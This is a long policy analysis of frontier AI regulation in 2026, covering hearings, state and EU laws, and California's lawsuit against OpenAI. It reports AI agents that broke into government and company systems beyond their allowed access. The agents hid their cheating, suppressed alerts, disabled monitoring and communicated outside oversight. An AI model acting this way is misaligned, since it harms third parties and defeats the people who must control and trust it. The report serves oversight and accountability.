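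States can also try rules that others have rejected, such as Illinois's audits, and Congress can learn from those audits only if they take place. State enforcement is a useful backup because a state attorney general can still act if a federal official is slow or politically close to a developer.

The argument that state laws create a patchwork is stronger for AI in general than for frontier safety. A company that sells hiring software may face different rules in every state, but the three frontier laws share most of their definitions. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the usual deadline in all three and can use much the same framework for each. The state laws could diverge later, particularly if each state requires its own audit.

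Congress could reduce the duplication by requiring states to accept a federal report or audit wherever it covers the same requirements as their own. New York's law already allows something similar for incident reports. Developers would avoid most of the repeated paperwork, and states could still require more than federal law does.

### The $600 billion estimate

Trevor Wagener, chief economist at the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

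About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI, not savings in the ordinary sense. His estimate holds only if state laws slow adoption, slower adoption reduces productivity, and lower productivity reduces taxable income. Broadband Breakfast notes that the adoption and productivity figures are CCIA's own assumptions and that no independent estimate supports them.

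The total depends heavily on those assumptions. If state laws slow adoption half as much as Wagener supposes, and revenue falls in proportion, the total drops to about $320 billion. If they do not slow it at all, only about $39 billion remains. If the federal government collects roughly 17 cents of each extra dollar of output, $561 billion in revenue would require about $3.3 trillion in additional output, which is a lot to attribute to removing state laws. Some rules might speed up adoption by making hospitals and banks more willing to trust AI.

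CCIA's estimate also covers state AI laws in general, most of which have nothing to do with frontier safety. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would still let states regulate the businesses and public bodies that use AI, and those rules are the most likely to affect adoption. The section's effect on federal revenue would therefore be a small fraction of CCIA's figure, even if every assumption behind that figure were right. Because the estimate covers only federal revenue, it leaves out any harm that the state laws prevent.

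### What could pass in the next Congress?

In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December vote on a combined AI bill, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill is still in committee, and the November election has changed the prospects for any successor. Lau and colleagues put the new House at at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans, and the Senate at 56 to 44.

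| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | Up to 31 |

A ceiling like the one in the June draft would have trouble passing a Democratic House, since leading Democrats on AI had already rejected it. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and will probably not vote to override it without a strong replacement. He has proposed federal safety rules with independent verification and fines.

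A federal floor could pass the House without any Republicans. Four Republican senators might also vote for it. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who favours strict AI rules, names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn among the Republicans who have led the push for action. A presidential veto is a bigger obstacle. Trump has opposed binding AI regulation, and both outlines would protect the kind of state law his executive order targets. Even Wiblin thinks overriding a veto would be very hard at today's level of concern, unless Congress weakened the rules until they were of little use.

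Congress could get around a veto by adding narrower measures to a bill the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. Wiblin suggests that whistleblower protection, incident reporting and shutdown switches might attract large majorities in both parties. Supporters of preemption could also try adding it to such a bill, but they too would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

Delay favours the states. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January whatever Congress does, and Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Developers that want uniform rules may therefore have to accept a stricter federal law than they could have had in June.

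## What do hearings and parliamentary inquiries achieve?

Hearings can make a company explain its actions in public, but lawmakers depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. In September 2026, US senators sent OpenAI questions about the Hugging Face attack and held a hearing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, and the hearing added little to what was already public. A week later, members of an Australian inquiry learned more by questioning an OpenAI executive about a different break-in. Neither the hearing nor the inquiry had led to a new law by early December.

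### What can a committee demand?

Most congressional inquiries begin with a letter, which a company may answer in full, in part or not at all. A company may also decline an invitation to testify, though many accept. Google, for instance, sent a vice-president to a House hearing on AI security in June 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

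A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Some committee chairs can issue one alone, while others need a vote or the agreement of the other party's senior member.

| What a US committee can do | Can a company refuse? |
|---|---|
| Send questions or request documents | Yes |
| Invite an executive to a hearing or a private interview | Yes |
| Subpoena documents or testimony | Only on limited legal grounds |
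| Take testimony under oath | A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury |
| Publish findings | No, the committee does not need the company's consent |
| Draft a bill | No, but both chambers must pass it before it can become law |

Individuals can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, but a company has no such right. If a company defies a subpoena, the full House or Senate can hold it in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. An administration friendly to the company may decline to prosecute. Congress can also ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but that can take months or years.

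The majority party largely decides who asks the questions. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a private interview about chip exports in December, the Republican majority dropped the House Intelligence Committee from the session over its senior Democrat's objections, according to IBTimes Australia's *House Intelligence Committee Is Dropped From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026).

Parliamentary committees in Australia and Britain can generally summon people and documents within the country, but they cannot easily force an executive in California to attend. They publish recommendations that the government can reject.

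### The letters to OpenAI

House Democrats were the first to write to OpenAI, in a letter of 10 August that asked for the agents' logs and called for oversight hearings (Representative Casar's office, 2026). OpenAI replied three weeks later, mostly by pointing to a conference talk, a blog post and published reports.

In a second letter, Representative Greg Casar (2026) called this reply insufficient. OpenAI had not released the logs or said how often its models had gained unauthorised access to the internet. It also had not explained how it classified the models under its own safety framework, or addressed reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. The company had told Bloomberg that it was in contact with law enforcement, but Casar wrote that it had not named any agency in its reply to Congress.

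Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had more authority because he chaired a Senate subcommittee that oversees disaster management. His letter of 9 September contained 16 questions and demanded documents by 1 October. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after it had detected rogue behaviour, and complained that its published report left out important details. Dates in Casar's letter support the first criticism. The agents first got past OpenAI's internet controls on 26 May, and the company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack began on 11 July.

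On the same day as Hawley, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, sent seven questions due by 24 September. He asked how OpenAI had failed to notice its agents posting nearly 20,000 messages on a German website over several weeks, and why it had then released GPT-6 Astra, a model it had described as "less monitorable". Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, separately asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models. OpenAI responded to the senators with a press statement saying it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

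These letters contain allegations as well as established facts, and they sometimes conflict. Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research data covering a single week, but the dates in Casar's letter span 18 days. A committee with the underlying records could have resolved the discrepancy.

### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley held his hearing the day before OpenAI's answers were due. None of the five witnesses worked for OpenAI, so none of them could say why the tests had continued or what the company had left out of its report.

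METR's president, Chris Painter, repeated findings METR had published in August, including that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board. He also explained that agents now work so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. He urged companies and the government to publish more about models' abilities, how well safeguards work, and incidents, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

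Liu also reported what the other witnesses told senators. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. When a senator asked how soon AI systems might communicate in ways people could not clearly interpret, he answered, "Minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason partly in language they could not fully understand, and he knew of no reliable technical solution. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project warned that companies could put AI systems in charge of building their successors, with less direct human supervision.

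Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, pointed out that criminal laws usually require proof of human intent, a requirement that is hard to apply to an AI agent acting alone. He suggested that lawmakers consider strict liability when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The AI tried thousands of passwords, but the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

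The senators disagreed about China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked.

The hearing ended without agreement on next steps. By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have published answers to Hawley's questions, and there was no sign of a Senate subpoena. Hawley argued at the hearing that developers should pay for the damage their products cause. His liability bill with Senator Chris Murphy is based on the same idea, but Congress has not passed it.

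Law enforcement agencies were quicker to compel companies to provide information. By 1 October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, and attorneys general from 15 states were seeking information about the attack. In CBS News's *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information to Bonta's office. These investigations could lead to court cases, but prosecutors often keep evidence confidential, whereas a committee can publish what it finds.

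### Altman's call for licences in 2023

Altman had been more willing to appear three years earlier. On 16 May 2023, he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Blumenthal and Hawley that a federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licences. He also proposed safety tests and independent audits. The hearing put the head of a leading developer on record as favouring mandatory licensing, though it did not uncover any wrongdoing.

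Congress never created the agency. Later in 2023, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, organised nine private "AI Insight Forums" with executives and experts. His bipartisan group then recommended at least $32 billion in federal spending on AI (Jalonick, 2024), but Congress did little to follow up. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. Lawmakers can quote his 2023 testimony, but it did not commit OpenAI to supporting any particular bill.

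*The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that the private forums contributed to the failure of several bills because neither the press nor the public could understand the proposals. Private meetings do leave outsiders unable to check what executives claim. It is less clear that openness would have saved the bills, because Altman's licensing proposal got a public hearing and also failed.

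### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, early on 19 June local time. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
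|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the break-in after reviewing old test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email about 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
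| 6 October | OpenAI testifies in Sydney |
| 23 November | A minister gives parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages |

OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell the agency. A 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have required it to report by 15 August.

Altman declined to attend this hearing too, but OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The prime minister had already announced the break-in, and OpenAI had apologised a week earlier, as SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported. The committee therefore mainly learned why the company had been so slow.

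Kwon said that OpenAI had wanted to establish more facts before telling those affected. He said it had emailed a general inbox instead of contacting ministers because staff saw the break-in as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, so the government may have depended on the company responsible to learn of it.

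Kwon also committed OpenAI to notifying affected organisations in future even if it did not yet understand what had happened, and outsiders can check whether it does. He said OpenAI had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That will make it harder for either company to oppose such a rule in principle, though they could still object to its deadline or definitions.

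The documents released in November showed how slowly news of the break-in had moved through the Australian government, which OpenAI's testimony could not show. They came from a request by Senator Fatima Payman, not from the hearing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the incident also led to a taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027. The taskforce already existed when Kwon testified, so his evidence cannot have prompted it.

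### What did the three hearings add?

| Hearing | What it added to the public record | What followed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate, May 2023 | Altman's support for federal licences | Private forums and a report, but no licensing law |
| US Senate, 30 September 2026 | Expert explanations and proposals, but few new facts about OpenAI | No agreed next steps or apparent public reply to Hawley |
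| Australian parliament, 6 October 2026 | OpenAI's reasons for its delay, and its support for mandatory reporting | Documents released separately; a safety law expected in 2027 |

The Australian hearing produced more new information mainly because someone from OpenAI was there to answer questions. But even Kwon's evidence relied on OpenAI's own review of its records. Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar access to Australian government systems. The committee had no practical way to check that claim during a hearing.

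Independent experts do not fully solve this problem. Painter's account, for example, was based on the records that OpenAI had let METR see. A subpoena could give a committee its own access, but the committee would then need people who could interpret thousands of agent logs. Congress used to have an Office of Technology Assessment with its own scientific staff, but closed it in 1995.

The volume of evidence makes the shortage worse. One person reading an item a minute for eight hours a day would need 146 days to get through the agents' 70,000 messages and files, and more if the files are long. OpenAI said its own wider review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 specialised chips and cost more than $500,000 a day. A congressional committee could not repeat that work, but its staff could choose a sample of records and have independent specialists check them.

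Hearings can be useful even when they reveal no secrets. Ohm testified about a gap in criminal law that legislators could fix, and the Monterrey case showed that a basic precaution can stop an AI-assisted attack. Lawmakers and reporters can also compare a company's later conduct with what its witness promised. But nothing requires a committee to turn any of this into a bill, and members can get publicity from a hearing even if they do no further work.

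A committee can get more from a hearing by collecting documents first. Senators could then ask an executive why a particular alarm did not stop a particular test, instead of asking for a general account of what happened. Hawley scheduled his hearing before the deadline for documents. He could have held a second session afterward, but there is no sign that he did.

### The dispute over a committee for AI

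Several committees in Congress deal with AI, including those responsible for commerce, homeland security and the courts. In September, Senator Gallego asked Senate leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI, a special panel for a single subject (Senator Gallego's office, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

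The idea became part of the Democrats' leadership contest after the midterm elections. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper (2026) of Colorado asked Schumer and his challenger, Van Hollen, for their plans on AI and proposed a select committee with enough power and resources to keep up with the technology. Van Hollen preferred a joint committee with members from both chambers. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026) reports that his version would complement existing committees without taking over their legislative work.

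Existing committee chairs have reasons to resist a select committee on AI. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from committees like his "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Ron Wyden, who will lead the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming House chairs lobbied against a select committee to protect their own authority, although Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, had not ruled one out in October.

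The dispute over a new AI committee is partly about power, but there are also practical objections. The committee would have to hire staff and agree on rules, and it could duplicate hearings that other committees are already planning. If it had exclusive control over AI bills, its chair alone could block all of them.

A select committee that investigated but did not handle legislation would avoid much of this conflict. The House select committee on China, for example, can hold hearings and recommend policies but cannot send bills to the floor. An AI committee could employ technical specialists, keep records of incidents and pass its findings to the committees that write laws. It would need subpoena power; otherwise it would depend on voluntary answers, as Casar and Blumenthal did.

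Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December. He has not taken a public position on a select committee. His spokeswoman has said he is preparing an AI agenda with the incoming chairs, which suggests that existing committees will do most of the early work. House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to quickly assess the causes of AI incidents. As an informal group, the caucus cannot issue subpoenas.

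Van Hollen also supported a faster route to a vote, which might do more to prevent hearings from producing no legislation. Under the proposed Senate rule, qualifying bipartisan bills that a committee had approved could reach the floor sooner but would need a two-thirds majority to pass. That is 67 votes if every senator takes part, seven more than it normally takes to end debate. The rule would therefore help most with narrow measures that already have wide support.

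### Who will investigate in January?

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) explains that Democrats will gain control of committees and their subpoena power when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and his Democratic successor will have to decide whether to pursue OpenAI's answers. Blumenthal and Casar will be in the majority, but that alone will not entitle them to issue subpoenas.

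Frontier safety will have to compete for lawmakers' attention, because many of the investigations they promised in late November concern Nvidia, its chip exports and President Trump's role in reinstating Huang. Huang's testimony in early December increased the pressure for regulation, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), but an inquiry into chip sales will not establish how often AI agents escape from tests.

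Republicans and Democrats may cooperate to some extent. Cruz said he hoped the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, and Hawley and Blumenthal have pressed OpenAI on similar points. A new investigation could start with Casar's unanswered questions, especially how many times in the past year OpenAI's internal models exceeded their authority. If OpenAI still declines to answer, a committee could subpoena the records before it invites Altman again.

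## Have the laws changed what developers do?

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act have led companies to write some new safety documents, but no study appears to have measured whether the laws have made frontier AI safer. Most leading developers had published safety frameworks before either law applied to them, and a 2026 study found that companies often change those frameworks without clearly saying what changed. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a penalty under either law. The most serious official action so far, California's lawsuit against OpenAI, relies on older legislation.

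These laws could lead companies to publish more, make what they publish more useful, or act more safely. Counting documents is much easier than measuring safety, so most of the evidence concerns publication.

### Are companies publishing more?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a frontier safety policy by December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The first policies appeared in September 2023, so SB 53 cannot explain why they exist. California's legislators acknowledged this in the law's findings.

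*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), published in September, also counted twelve companies, so SB 53 had not visibly added any to the list in its first eight months. There may have been few left to add, but outsiders cannot calculate what share of large frontier developers have complied because the law creates no public register of them.

The effect of SB 53 is easier to see in Anthropic's documents. The company now has a Frontier Compliance Framework as well as its older Responsible Scaling Policy, and the new framework went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to explain material updates within 30 days, and Zhu found the wording of this promise almost identical to the statute's. Anthropic would probably not have written the framework without the law.

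Companies' general openness has risen and fallen for reasons other than the laws. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, including their training data, computing power and the use of their models. Developers averaged 37 points in 2023 and 58 a year later, while the best result climbed from 54 to 85, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The EU's duties for these models began only in August 2025, so they did not require the improvement. The researchers had asked companies to submit transparency reports, and the 14 that did made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

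The 2025 edition found that the average had fallen to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed the indicators and added new companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean any one company became more secretive. The edition came out a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so it provides a baseline for judging the law. By early December, however, there was no sign of a 2026 edition to compare it with.

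### Is what they publish more useful?

Outsiders can use a safety framework to hold a company to its commitments only if they can tell what it promised and notice when the promise changes. SaferAI's researchers had already found that many frameworks were too vague for outsiders to tell what was promised. Zhu examined whether outsiders could notice changes, using 43 versions of the twelve companies' frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions.

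Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, who had to act, what triggered a duty or how firm a promise was, and then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about the change.

Zhu's strict test counts a material change to a company's framework as "silent" unless the company's announcement describes it clearly. The lenient test also accepts vague mentions. On the strict test, 64% of material changes were silent, compared with 30% on the lenient test.

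Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Under the strict test, companies did not disclose 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. xAI published five versions of its framework without explaining any of the revisions. Across the industry, companies changed the text of nine files but kept the same web address or version label.

Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy with each recent revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so readers can see every change. Changes to the compliance framework that SB 53 prompted are harder to check. The framework lists what changed between versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal that hosts it, so readers have to trust the list.

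The study has weaknesses. A Claude model, made by Anthropic, did the first round of classification. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked the rest, but no second person classified them independently. Repeated runs gave fairly consistent results, though the same model can make the same mistakes each time. Weakening a commitment does not always reduce safety, since a company might drop a test that had proved misleading. The study also measures how much change companies disclose, but does not test whether they disclosed more once SB 53 applied.

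SB 53 requires a company to give reasons for a material change, and Zhu proposes that the company also list the commitments it changed. Without a list, a company could truthfully explain that it had found a better test for biological risk and not mention that it had also stopped inviting outsiders to run the test. A list would reveal the second change with little extra work for the company.

No published review appears to have graded company frameworks against the ten subjects that SB 53 requires them to cover. Compliance with the EU's Code of Practice is even harder for outsiders to study, because they cannot read the full documents that signatories send to the AI Office.

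### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The company did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*.

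Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, argued that the High rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before release. If so, OpenAI broke SB 53 as well as its own policy, because the law requires large developers to comply with their frameworks.

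OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, though it conceded the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to a clarification in the safety report it published with the model, which states that the extra safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (broadly, the ability to work independently for long periods).

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that the company also trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. These protections mainly stop people from misusing the model. They do not answer the complaint, which concerns safeguards against what the model might do on its own.

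The ambiguity helps OpenAI legally, because it would be hard to prove that the company broke a rule with two plausible readings. It also supports the criticism of laws that make companies follow rules they write themselves. OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and published its preferred reading only when it released the model the sentence applied to. If the clarification was a material change, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework, with reasons, within 30 days of the change.

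There was no public sign by early December that California's attorney general had acted on the complaint. The disputed wording looked more important after July, when agents based on other OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating. The disputed safeguards are meant to prevent that kind of behaviour. The attack does not prove a breach in February, but a regulator able to demand clearer wording could have settled the question beforehand.

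### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law and of creating a public nuisance through unsafe development and testing. Both claims rest on general laws much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break other statutes, so a violation of SB 53 could still support the first claim.

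Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far larger if the court counted a separate violation for every person a misleading statement reached.

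According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That number partly answers a question that members of Congress had asked OpenAI without success, though it is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Reports made under SB 53 are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI had reported any of these cases to the state's emergency office.

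Bonta says OpenAI is still withholding information. According to the complaint, quoted in Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Bonta's office told reporters that the incidents "may just be the tip of the iceberg" (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

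OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

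The case rests partly on OpenAI's public statements. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public its testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping.

The suit also gives companies another reason to keep quiet about their failures, because the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

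### The EU's first information requests

The European Commission gained power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, from the legal publisher Mondaq, dates them to 29 August.

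Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require developers of general-purpose models to provide documents and other evidence of compliance. The Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which makes them sound optional, but the rules that let a company decline a simple request are separate ones for certain AI systems.

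In one set of requests, on safety, the Commission asked about security, independent outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. It did not name the recipients, but its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance. The duty to publish these summaries took effect a year earlier, so this is the clearest official evidence that many developers had not produced a required type of document. Some of these companies may not have been in breach, because developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. There is no published total of companies with this duty, so the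 figure cannot be used to calculate a compliance rate.

By 11 September, the Commission had the power to enforce the AI Act in full, but it had only just started asking companies questions. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier was premature when he told journalists that day, "The AI Act is fully enforced" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, the Commission was still reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

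By 2 December the AI Office had opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. It had also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. There was no public sign of a fine, a restriction or a recall.

The requests for training-data summaries could soon provide good evidence about the effect of enforcement. For a year, companies were required to publish these summaries, but the Commission could not fine them for failing to do so. If many of the 30 companies publish summaries in the months after receiving a request, the most likely reason is the threat of a fine. That would show that enforcement gets companies to publish documents, but it would not show that enforcement makes models safer.

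### Are developers acting more safely?

SB 53 did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, which happened more than six months after the law took effect, at a company that had a published safety framework. But one attack cannot show how many others would have happened without the law, and there is no earlier count to compare with the 80 losses of control.

Even a yearly count of incidents could be misleading. If a developer lost control of agents 40 times in 100,000 test runs one year and 80 times in a million runs the next, the number of incidents would double but the rate would fall by 80%. The count could also rise because the developer had become better at detecting incidents. To measure safety, researchers would need the number of runs, a stable definition of an incident and an estimate of how many incidents the developer misses.

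Researchers also cannot easily compare developers the laws cover with similar developers they don't cover, because only a few companies build frontier models and most of them operate in both California and the EU. Researchers can look at what developers changed and when, but other events often explain the timing better than the laws do.

| Change | Timing | Could the laws explain it? | Other explanations |
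|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve companies publish safety frameworks | September 2023 to December 2025 | Hardly, for the earliest; later ones may have anticipated legislation | Voluntary policies and the Seoul commitments |
| Transparency scores rise | 2023 to 2024 | No duty yet in force | Researchers asked for reports and published scores |
| Anthropic writes a compliance framework | From December 2025 | Yes, its wording follows SB 53 | None as convincing |
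| OpenAI strengthens its safeguards and test environments | After July 2026 | Possibly, through the threat of investigation | The Hugging Face attack and the criticism that followed |

The attack seems to have had a stronger effect on OpenAI than SB 53's reporting rule, which state officials said did not apply. After the attack, the company promised to isolate its test environments better and intervene faster when agents misbehave. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI also asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. SB 53 does not specifically require this monitoring. The proposed rule was aimed at the failure OpenAI had just experienced.

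Customers and investors may also influence developers. A bank will not give an AI agent access to its records unless it trusts the agent to stay within its permissions, and investors may worry about lawsuits or a forced shutdown. These pressures could easily outweigh a $1 million fine, but the studies of frameworks and transparency do not measure them.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge the law, which had been in force for a month (*Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a later report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, presents the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. It describes the state as trusting companies to manage risks and then verifying their claims. Some contributors to the Carnegie report have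 since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports.

SB 53 has so far produced little evidence that the public can use. Even the state's first annual report on safety incidents will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2025), so readers will not be able to use it to compare developers.

### What does compliance cost?

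Neither Zhu's study nor the transparency index measures what companies spend on compliance. The trade group CCIA's $600 billion estimate concerns state AI laws in general, so it does not show what a safety framework costs.

The largest developers already published documents similar to those SB 53 requires, so their new costs are probably mainly legal review, state filings and the internal whistleblower channel. If this work takes a team costing $3 million a year, that is 0.015% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 0.6% for one just above the law's $500 million threshold. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would spend 30% of it on the same team, which is the best argument for exempting small companies from the heavier duties.

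The EU rules have no revenue threshold, so smaller developers have paperwork too. Mätzler warns that the AI Office's first requests were "not as simple as the title may suggest". His firm represents model developers in the EU, so he has some direct knowledge, but he also benefits if developers decide they need help.

SB 53 has not visibly driven investors away from California. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the US total, according to an August report cited by the L.A. Times. But half of that money was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the total is weak evidence about smaller firms. It is also unknown how much investors would have put in without the law.

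Regulators could collect better figures at little expense. When a company files a framework or a transparency report, they could ask how many staff hours the document took and how many of those hours went on work the company would have done anyway. Separate figures for large and small developers would show whether the thresholds protect the companies they are meant to.
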